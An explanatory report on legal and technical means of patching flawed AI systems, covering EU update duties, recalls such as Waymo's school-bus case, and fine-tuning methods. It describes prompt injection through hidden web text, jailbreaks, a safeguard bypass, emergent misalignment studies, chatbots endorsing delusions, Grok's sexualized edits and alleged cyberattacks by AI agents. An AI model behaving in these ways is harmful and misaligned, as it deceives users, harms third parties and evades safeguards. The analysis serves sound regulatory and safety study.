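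Remote processing is in scope if an installed app could not perform one of its functions without it and the app's manufacturer developed the processing software or had it developed under its own responsibility. The companion's app meets these conditions because it can't reply without the provider's hosted model. The provider would have to fix vulnerabilities in that model for at least five years. It would have no such duty if it offered the same model only through a website, even though an attacker could steal the same conversations.

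The EU's NIS 2 Directive separately requires larger companies that run cloud services to manage security risks to their own networks and systems, but it does not set a support period for a browser chatbot. A model that runs entirely offline may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act too. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), connectivity is crucial to whether that Act applies, whereas the EU's AI Act covers models and systems whether or not they are connected.

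The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* considers a bank that adds another company's support chat to its app. The bank must treat the chat like a third-party component, not as part of its own remote processing, because it neither developed nor commissioned the chat. It must therefore assess the risks, isolate the chat from its core systems and check the other company's security.

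A wellbeing app that calls the provider's model through an API seems to be in much the same position. The integrator must deal with vulnerabilities in the whole app, including those that come from the model, but it can't retrain the model without its weights. It could disable a function, restrict what the model can access or switch to a different model. The draft guidance encourages manufacturers to have their cloud suppliers inform them about changes, but the Act apparently does not require a provider that supplies only API access to tell the integrator about them.

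### Prompt injection as a vulnerability

In *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that a model will read, such as hidden text on a web page that makes the companion reveal a user's earlier conversations. The model may follow them because it receives the provider's instructions, the user's message and the web page as a single stream of text.

This fits the Act's definition of a vulnerability fairly well. An attacker is targeting confidential data, and the definition includes any "susceptibility", not just coding mistakes. CMS's *AI in every product* describes this kind of attack as exploiting a vulnerability that typically arises when a company integrates a model into a product, rather than within the model. If that is right, the most useful fix may be to restrict what the model can do after reading an untrusted page, which the integrator can often do without waiting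 for the provider.

It is harder to decide when a manufacturer has fixed the problem. NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, argues that "known exploitable vulnerability" becomes unclear when the flaw is a tendency that only sometimes appears. Annex I requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on the market. A strict reading could exclude every chatbot that browses the web, because developers have no reliable way to make a model separate instructions from data.

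However, the requirement applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, so a less drastic reading is more plausible. The provider would have to make attacks less likely to succeed and limit the damage when they do. A low success rate would not be enough by itself. Under the Act, a flaw is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively in practice, and an attack that works once in a hundred attempts is still useful to someone who can plant the same text on thousands of pages.

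Jailbreaking, in which users persuade a chatbot to break its own rules, is a less clear case. The Act's definition of a severe incident refers to the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of data or functions, or to the introduction of malicious code. A jailbreak that gave access to another person's account would clearly qualify, but one that only produced forbidden text, such as an obscene poem, probably would not, because nobody would have stolen data or disabled anything.

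The Act probably does not cover the companion chatbot's agreement with delusions. A lawyer might argue that it does, because EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include circumstances that could harm a system's users, and a delusional message could be such a circumstance. This argument is weak because a vulnerability is something that a threat can "exploit", and a person who sincerely believes that strangers are sending coded messages is not exploiting the chatbot. The Act's requirements also concern cybersecurity, so a regulator would have to interpret them very broadly to cover bad advice.

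### Separating security fixes from other changes

Annex I requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from functionality updates "where technically feasible". The aim is to deliver fixes promptly and let users stay secure without accepting new features.

The European Commission illustrates the rule with a smart home device that fails to check security certificates properly. The manufacturer can correct the checking routine alone, so it should not bundle the correction with new features. The exception covers a PDF reader whose vulnerability lies in the code that interprets files. Replacing this code makes the reader stricter, so it can no longer open some files that it used to open. Because the manufacturer can't separate the fix from this change in functionality, it may release both together.

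Filters and permissions are fairly easy to update separately from the rest of a system. For example, the companion's provider could block the model from sending data to unfamiliar addresses without changing anything else. But training the model to ignore instructions in web pages may also alter its answers on unrelated subjects, as happened when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer.

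A provider that retrains its model can probably comply by relying on the exception. It would argue that it had to retrain and that the side effects were unavoidable, like the PDF reader's rejected files. An authority might ask whether a filter would have been enough. The provider would have a much weaker case if it included the security training only in a new snapshot that also had a different personality and a new image generator, because it could have trained the March snapshot against the attack and released the other changes later.

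The comparison with the PDF reader is imperfect, however, because its developers can work out which files the stricter code will reject and warn users. The companion's provider does not know which answers have changed unless it tests them. It can therefore satisfy the wording of the separation rule and still deliver a mixture of security improvements and unrelated changes that neither the provider nor the users can fully describe. Users of a hosted model also cannot postpone the update if the provider points the alias to the new version.

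### Updates that consumers can demand

Consumer contract law covers a much wider range of flaws. Directive (EU) 2019/770, the Digital Content Directive, has applied since 1 January 2022. It protects consumers who pay for digital content or a digital service, and those who provide personal data that the trader uses for more than supplying the service or meeting legal obligations. It applies whether the software runs in a browser or on a phone.

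Article 8(2) requires the trader to supply the updates needed to keep the service in conformity, including security updates, and to tell the consumer about them. This duty lasts for the length of the contract if the service is a subscription, or for as long as the consumer can reasonably expect if it is a one-off purchase.

"Conformity" means that the service matches the contract, suits its normal purposes and is as good as a consumer can reasonably expect for its type. A companion that reinforces delusions arguably fails this test, although its provider might reply that most companions do the same. That reply would weaken as competitors improved, and in Moore and colleagues' test GPT-5.4 already did much better than GPT-4o. The directive requires a subscription to stay in conformity throughout, but it is unclear whether the standard rises when other products get better.

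A consumer can demand a fix without first suffering an injury, unlike a claimant under the Product Liability Directive. If a problem appears during a subscription, the trader has to prove that the service was in conformity, which helps a consumer who cannot inspect the model. A warning in the terms of service that the chatbot may endorse false beliefs would not protect the provider, because the consumer has to accept any such departure from the normal standard expressly and separately.

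The trader must bring the service into conformity free of charge and within a reasonable time, unless that is impossible or disproportionately expensive. In that case, the consumer can have the price reduced or, if the problem is more than minor, end the contract. A provider that knows no reliable way to stop its model from endorsing delusions may therefore owe its customers money instead of a working patch. In practice, a person who is convinced by the companion's replies is also unlikely to complain about them.

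The duty falls on the business that has the contract with the consumer. The wellbeing service's clients can demand an update from the integrator, even though only the provider can retrain the model. The integrator may be able to recover its costs from the provider under national law, but the directive gives it no right to an update from the provider because it is not a consumer.

Directive (EU) 2019/771 has a similar rule for physical goods. Suppose a toy manufacturer puts the companion into a talking bear. Under Article 7(3), the shop that sells the bear must ensure that the buyer receives the updates needed to keep it in conformity. If the sale includes a continuing digital service, this duty lasts for two years, or for as long as the contract promises the service if that is longer. The shop will need help from the manufacturer, which will need help from the model provider. The Cyber Resilience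 Act would also apply to the bear, and it requires stricter security checks before sale for internet-connected toys that talk.

### When a required update makes the service worse

Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 sets conditions on changes to a continuing service that go "beyond what is necessary" to keep it in conformity. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the consumer must not pay extra, and the trader must explain the change clearly. If the change will make the service worse in more than a minor way, the trader must also give reasonable advance notice. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later.

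A subscriber might talk to the companion mostly about her religious faith. In June, the provider releases the retrained snapshot, which no longer agrees with people who believe they receive secret messages, but also suggests seeing a doctor whenever someone mentions prayer. The provider would argue that Article 19 does not apply, because the patch was necessary to restore conformity. She would answer that the companion could stop agreeing with delusions without treating prayer as a symptom.

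The outcome may depend on whether a narrower fix was available. If one was, the damage to conversations about faith went beyond what was necessary, and she can end the contract. If not, she may still have a claim under the ordinary rules, because a companion that can't hold a normal conversation about religion arguably lacks a quality that consumers can expect. The June snapshot would then itself be out of conformity, and the provider would owe her another update. The same contract can therefore require a patch and give the customer a remedy for its side effects.

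The notice requirement is hard to meet for a regression because a provider can't give advance notice of a problem it hasn't found. It can announce only the changes it knows about, such as that the companion will be less agreeable. If it releases an update silently, the subscriber receives no notice and could argue that the 30 days have not begun.

Providers can avoid the right to terminate by letting consumers keep the unmodified service at no extra cost, which amounts to version pinning, but the old version must remain in conformity. A provider could therefore use this option for an update that only changed the companion's voice or sense of humor, but not for one that fixed a serious flaw. The goods directive has no equivalent of Article 19, so the owner of the talking bear would have to argue that the update made the bear non-conforming.

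### UK rules for connected products

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations have applied since 29 April 2024. They ban universal default passwords on consumer products that connect to the internet or a network, and require manufacturers to provide a contact for security reports. Manufacturers must also publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, but the law does not set a minimum length. These rules would cover the talking bear but not a companion app sold on its own.

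The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality. If the contract allows the trader to modify the content, the modified version must meet the same standard. Unlike Directive 2019/770, the Act does not expressly require traders to supply updates. It is also debatable whether a hosted chatbot is digital content or a service.

### Flaws outside every update duty

Some flaws fall outside all of these duties. If the companion helps a user find a former partner's new address, the person in danger has no contract with the provider, the user received what he asked for, and nobody has attacked the software. The provider might have to pay compensation after an injury, but neither EU update duty clearly requires it to fix the flaw beforehand. A business that buys access to a model has only the rights in its own contract.

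The table shows whether EU law requires an update for each flaw, assuming the product goes on the market after 11 December 2027. The entries for Directive 2019/771 assume the model is part of a physical product such as the bear.

| Flaw | Cyber Resilience Act | Directive 2019/770 (digital services) | Directive 2019/771 (goods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an installed app or a toy reveal conversations | Yes, if the risk requires it | Yes, for the app | Yes, for the toy |
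| The same flaw in a browser-only chatbot | No | Yes | Does not apply |
| The chatbot endorses a user's delusions | No | Probably | Probably |
| Replies become duller or less accurate | No | Only if they fall below the promised or normal standard | Only if they fall below the promised or normal standard |
| The chatbot helps a user stalk someone | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| A model that a business uses through an API gives harmful advice | No | No duty to the business | No duty to the business |
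| A free, non-commercial open-source model gives harmful advice | No | No | Does not apply |

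## Orders to correct, recall or withdraw an AI system

When a supplier leaves a dangerous flaw in place, a regulator can sometimes force it to act. The regulator must then check whether the fix worked, which may take far longer than installing it. The most developed system of this kind covers American cars. It has already had to deal with driverless taxis whose AI software kept malfunctioning after a fix. The taxis are run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

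In American vehicle law, a *recall* is a formal campaign to report a safety defect and remedy it free of charge. If the remedy is a software update, the owner doesn't have to take the car anywhere. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a recall means getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it, while a *withdrawal* means stopping further supply.

### Vehicle recalls in the United States

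Unlike European authorities, which use type approval, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before they go on sale. It relies heavily on manufacturers to report defects afterwards. Under the U.S. Code (2015), a manufacturer must give notice of a defect and remedy it once it has learned of the defect and decided in good faith that it affects safety. This duty is binding, although news reports often call the recalls voluntary because the manufacturer makes the decision.

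If the manufacturer denies that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate. The manufacturer and any other interested person may present arguments. If the Secretary of Transportation then decides that the defect exists, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to order both notification and a remedy.

Under *49 USC 30120*, a manufacturer that does not repair a vehicle adequately within a reasonable time must replace it or refund the price, less depreciation. This gives an ordinary carmaker a strong incentive to make adequate repairs, but it gives Waymo little incentive because Waymo owns its fleet and would owe the refund to itself.

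### How an update made Waymo's cars pass school buses

Texas drivers must stop, and remain stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals, which are usually flashing red lights and a hinged arm with a stop sign. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still on.

A software update caused this. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the system predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car would move on to clear the road. The older software had the same features without this problem,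 so the defect was a regression.

The first known case occurred on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a media report about a car in Atlanta that had driven around the front of a bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) judged that earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. That month, Waymo's engineers found the cause while studying a rise in such incidents. On October 30 the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and after validating the fix, installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions.

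Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a November 20 letter from the school district's lawyers, reports 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The rollout took until November 17, so some of these five cars may not have had the fix yet.

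The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in the early morning and late afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The demand was not binding, and Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). Four days after the letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to, and whether it would file a recall for the fix, but ordered neither (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

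Waymo's safety board decided on December 2 to conduct a recall, and the company filed it on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles. All of them had received the update more than three weeks earlier, so the filing recorded a repair Waymo had already made. Waymo had no customers to notify because it owned the cars.

### Violations after the fix

The violations continued. Waymo had received its 20th citation by December 1, a district spokesperson told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). Early that month, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two of its cars. After the tests, Waymo "had another two or three violations," the district's transportation director said in School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the total was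 24.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, examined an incident from January 12. It can recommend changes but cannot enforce them, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The NTSB's preliminary findings, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), show that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed it, and the Waymo's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms.

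The November patch could not have prevented that mistake, because a person made it. The recall failed here if the defect was passing stopped school buses, but if the defect was the software's false conclusion that the car was blocking the bus, the January incident was a different problem.

The NTSB's investigation also covers an incident on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, which is almost three quarters of the cars Waymo owns according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess the remedy and look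 for the causes of the later incidents.

The query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behavior and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but a car can break the law without getting one.

### Checking whether the fix worked

NHTSA has stated that most of the incidents it identified came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. But the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before then, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. More incidents could therefore have occurred after the fix than before it even if the weekly rate was much lower afterward.

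Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the public can't calculate the rate because NHTSA marked the total as confidential. Austin's figures give a rough idea. The school district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week up to November 20. It recorded five more from then until mid-January, or about 0.6 a week, but schools were closed for part of that time. The fix may have helped without solving the problem.

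A proper comparison requires the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for that number, vehicle by vehicle, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which it sent on December 3. It also required:

- the software version in use at each incident, with video and an explanation of the system's decision
- every relevant test and analysis, including the measures of safety that Waymo used
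- every relevant modification since March 2020, with the version numbers before and after it
- any relevant change that Waymo might make in the next 120 days

This request was binding, unlike the November 24 email. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

A regulator investigating the companion chatbot would need similar records, showing which snapshot produced each harmful reply and how many conversations about delusions that snapshot had handled. A provider that changes its model without announcing it could make both hard to determine. The regulator would also have to check for regressions in conversations unrelated to delusions.

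In two later recalls, Waymo restricted its cars before it had a permanent fix. After finding that the cars might drive into standing water, Waymo tightened their weather limits and updated their maps by April 20, 2026. NHTSA (2026) accepted the recall report but required an amended one describing the final remedy. When cars had trouble with construction zones on freeways, Waymo (2026) restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes. According to NHTSA (2026), a software update to detect and avoid the zones was to follow. Such restrictions inconvenience passengers but reduce the danger while engineers test the patch. The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction.

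### Corrective duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system built on it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that builds an AI agent on someone else's model has duties for the system, while the model's developer has separate duties. The strictest rules for systems apply to uses the Act classes as "high-risk", such as screening job applicants.

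Article 20 requires providers of high-risk systems to act without waiting for an order. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and the businesses using it. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and notify the authorities. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, a provider that discovers such drift would already have reason to act.

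However, Article 20 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

National market surveillance authorities police product safety. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days, or less if the authority or another product law sets a shorter deadline. If the company does not act adequately, the authority must restrict or ban the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Other member states and the Commission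 generally have three months to object to the authority's measures.

Fifteen working days is a short time to retrain and test a model. A provider facing such an order would probably add a filter, return to an older snapshot or switch off the affected function instead. Any of these could satisfy the authority, and the Act sets out no specific procedure for checking a corrected system for regressions.

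Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but an authority has less to enforce until the high-risk duties begin. Even then, the companion chatbot may fall outside such orders, because conversation alone does not make a system high-risk. Article 82 lets authorities demand changes to a system that is dangerous despite complying with the Act, but only if it is high-risk. An authority would therefore need to find another breach. It might argue that the chatbot exploits the vulnerability of people with a mental illness, which Article 5 prohibits when it distorts their behavior and causes significant harm. That would be hard to establish against a provider that was trying to fix the flaw.

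For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots, the European Commission holds this power. Under Article 93, it can "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models). It may first hold talks with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding.

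These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access through its API or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts. It could run its own tests on a repaired model instead of relying on the developer's results.

### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users had it edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. The company first responded on 9 January by limiting image editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Within the next two days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people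 to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

Other regulators were still gathering evidence. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter, a demand to stop that usually warns of legal action. Of these measures, only the national blocks took effect without the company's cooperation. The investigations could lead to large fines, but opening them did not require xAI to make a particular technical change.

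Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the people shown did not consent. In mid-January it produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts. In a second round later that month, after the announced restrictions, it did so for 29 of 43. With samples this small, the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such images, while the chatbot still made them on request. The company had apparently fixed the account but not the chatbot, so a regulator that tested only the account would have concluded that the patch worked.

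### American consumer protection

Chatbots have no equivalent of NHTSA. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly rely on general laws against unfair or deceptive business practices.

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other chatbot companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", the same flaw the companion had. They asked for safety tests before release, clear warnings, independent audits and procedures for recalling models. The letter was a request, so a company would face no penalty for ignoring it, although a state could still sue over the underlying conduct.

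A recall procedure for a hosted model could be fairly simple. The companion's provider would decide in advance what evidence would justify taking a snapshot offline, who could make that decision and which older snapshot would replace it. But a replacement helps only if it lacks the flaw. If every earlier snapshot also endorsed delusions, the provider would have to restrict or suspend the service, and some users who depended on the companion would suddenly lose it.

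The FTC can issue several kinds of binding orders. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, but did not require them to change their products. Earlier orders went further. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photographs. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

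Deletion is easier to verify than repair, because an inspector does not have to judge whether the model now behaves well. It is also drastic, and a company would normally have to lose a case or agree to a settlement before being ordered to delete a model. The FTC can also reverse its orders. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews.

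California filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* on November 16, 2026, after alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, including one in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety.

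The allegations about testing concern an earlier stage than a product recall does, because a model can do harm before release. Under California's unfair competition law, the usual basis for claims about misleading statements, courts can order a company to stop unlawful practices and can impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, an injunction that set conditions on testing could matter more than the penalties. A judge would then have to decide, as NHTSA does, what evidence shows that the new safeguards work. Filing the suit does not by itself require OpenAI to change anything.

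## How model flaws are patched, and what each method disturbs

A regulator can order the companion's provider to correct its chatbot, but the provider has to choose how. It could switch something off within an hour or spend months training a replacement. The fastest methods leave the weights alone, so they only block or discourage the model's tendency to agree with delusions without removing it. Changing the weights can remove more of the flaw, but it can also alter replies on any other subject.

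### Switching off a feature or rolling back

Disabling a feature takes no data or training, and engineers can often do it in minutes. It stops the harm completely if the harm depends on that feature, but users lose everything else the feature did. The companion's flaw appears in ordinary conversation, so disabling a single feature would not remove it. The provider could cap the length of conversations, since Moore and colleagues found that long histories made a model worse at discouraging self-harm. But the companion would then forget much of what its users had told it, and that memory is a large part of what they pay for.

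Rolling back means pointing the alias at an older snapshot. This is almost as quick, and the provider has already tested that snapshot. But users lose every improvement made since then, and the older snapshot may have the same flaw.

The provider could also take the whole model offline. On June 12, 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1. A programmer can switch to another model for 19 days, but this may be much harder for someone who relies on a companion for daily support.

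### Rewriting the system prompt

The provider could add an instruction such as "do not confirm beliefs about secret messages" to the system prompt. Writing it takes an afternoon, it applies to every new request, and deleting it undoes the change. It probably won't work every time, because the model also responds to the rest of the conversation and to habits it learned in training. Testing can also miss its side effects, as happened when Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's replies.

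The same instruction can affect two snapshots differently. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, with a system prompt that called the model "a malicious, evil assistant". This method, known as *inoculation prompting*, is meant to make the model link the bad code to the instruction and behave normally without it. But harmless instructions, such as one describing the model as "maximally truth-seeking", also made the fine-tuned model give malicious or seriously harmful answers, though they had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1.

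In another of their experiments, the training data gave the model traits of Adolf Hitler, while the inoculation prompt, used as the system prompt, told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Telling the finished model never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes made it identify as Hitler. The rate varied widely between training runs, and this happened much less often with a different inoculation prompt. These models were deliberately flawed, but the result is a reason to retest instructions whenever the weights change, even instructions that only forbid something.

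Developers can also train the instruction instead of writing it. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prefix, a short block of numbers placed before every input and trained to make the model behave more like a safer reference model. For Meta's LLaMA-2, the prefix increased the number of parameters by only 0.003%. It reduced toxicity and bias and improved refusals of harmful requests about as much as switching to a model with stronger safety training. The text stayed fluent, though fluent text can still be wrong. To use this method, the companion's provider would first need a model that already handles delusions well.

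### Adding or retuning a classifier

Building a classifier requires examples of what to block and what to allow. Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks. In over 99% of cases, it blocks the technique that Amazon had reported. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

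Some of these *false positives* are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that slightly disguised harmful requests are still likely to be caught. At launch, Fable 5's margin covered almost all of biology. Staff later rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The update arrived on August 7, about two months after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that it cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

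Classifiers also use computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early Anthropic system on 5,000 real conversations and found that it increased the refusal rate by 0.38% and computing use by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses less computing power and runs a simple check first and a more demanding one second. Users may also mistake a block for a fault in the model if the supplier does not tell them about the block. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized for how it handled safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models, and decided to make those safeguards visible.

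For the companion, false positives could easily outnumber correct blocks. Suppose it handles a million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them involve delusions. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 950 dangerous conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. The harmless ones would probably include prayers, plots for novels and true reports of stalking. The provider could reduce the disruption by sending flagged conversations to a more cautious model instead of ending them.

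Blocking a reply also leaves its cause in place. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents that update their own memory, tools or weights in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*. They warn that scores for immediate blocking "cannot distinguish a stopped event from a repaired cause". If the companion has already saved a note that the user receives coded messages, it may bring the subject up again next week.

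### Fine-tuning on better replies

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of data. The provider would collect conversations like the ones that went wrong, write a good reply to each, and train the model to produce those replies. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives the standard objective, which training tries to make as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{patch}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{patch}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

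Here θ stands for the weights, x for a conversation, y for the good reply and D for the set of corrective examples. π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to conversation x. The objective falls as the good replies become more likely, and it has no term for conversations outside D.

The provider can use *reinforcement learning* instead of writing replies. A scoring system rates the model's own replies, and training makes high-scoring ones more common. To patch a flaw, the provider changes the scoring, for example by deducting points for endorsing a delusion. A score gives the model less guidance than a written reply, so the model can learn a shortcut. For example, the companion might learn to recommend a doctor in every conversation because doing so scores well.

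The training run itself may take only hours. Collecting the examples, checking them and testing the result can take weeks.

### Why a change to the weights spreads

Each training step moves the weights a small distance in the direction that most reduces the error on the patch data. That direction is the negative of the *gradient*, a list showing how the error responds to each weight. With a step size of η, the error on some other behavior changes by approximately:

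$$\Delta L_{\text{other}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{other}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{patch}}(\theta)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the patch also improves the other behavior, and if it is negative, the other behavior gets worse. Most weights in a language model contribute to most replies, so the total is unlikely to be exactly zero, as it would be if the two behaviors used separate weights. Each step may have a tiny effect, but the effects can add up over hundreds of steps.

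Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs of this in models' *activations*, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. Fine-tuning on a narrow task shifted the activations for the training prompts and the evaluation prompts in directions that overlapped to a moderate or high degree.

### A penalty for drifting from the old model

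A common safeguard is to add a penalty for differing from the old model:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{patch}}(\theta) + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{keep}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The second set of conversations, D-keep, contains examples of behavior the provider wants to preserve. The number β sets the penalty's weight relative to the patch. Reinforcement learning usually has a similar penalty, with the two models' positions in the KL divergence reversed.

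The penalty limits average change on conversations like those in D-keep. If D-keep includes questions about medicine and train times, answers on those subjects should stay close to the old ones. The penalty acts only once the model has drifted. It has no effect at the first step because the new model still equals the old one, and any small change leaves the divergence almost at zero.

The penalty does not directly protect conversations missing from D-keep. If no conversation in D-keep involves a woman whose former partner is following her, the patch can change the reply to her without increasing the penalty. Because the penalty is an average, one serious change among thousands of unchanged replies can also have little effect on it. The penalty also preserves bad behavior, so it works against the patch if D-keep includes conversations in which the March snapshot endorsed a delusion.

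### Narrow training that changed broad behavior

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to get money quickly. This is known as *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues showed that training on bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers for each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Models trained on the incorrect answers gave malicious or unethical replies to unrelated prompts, and models trained on the correct ones did not. When a user needed money, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice told them to rob a bank. Reinforcement learning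 that rewarded inaccurate answers also caused misalignment. A quarter of the health answers had to be wrong before mild misalignment appeared, compared with three quarters of the code.

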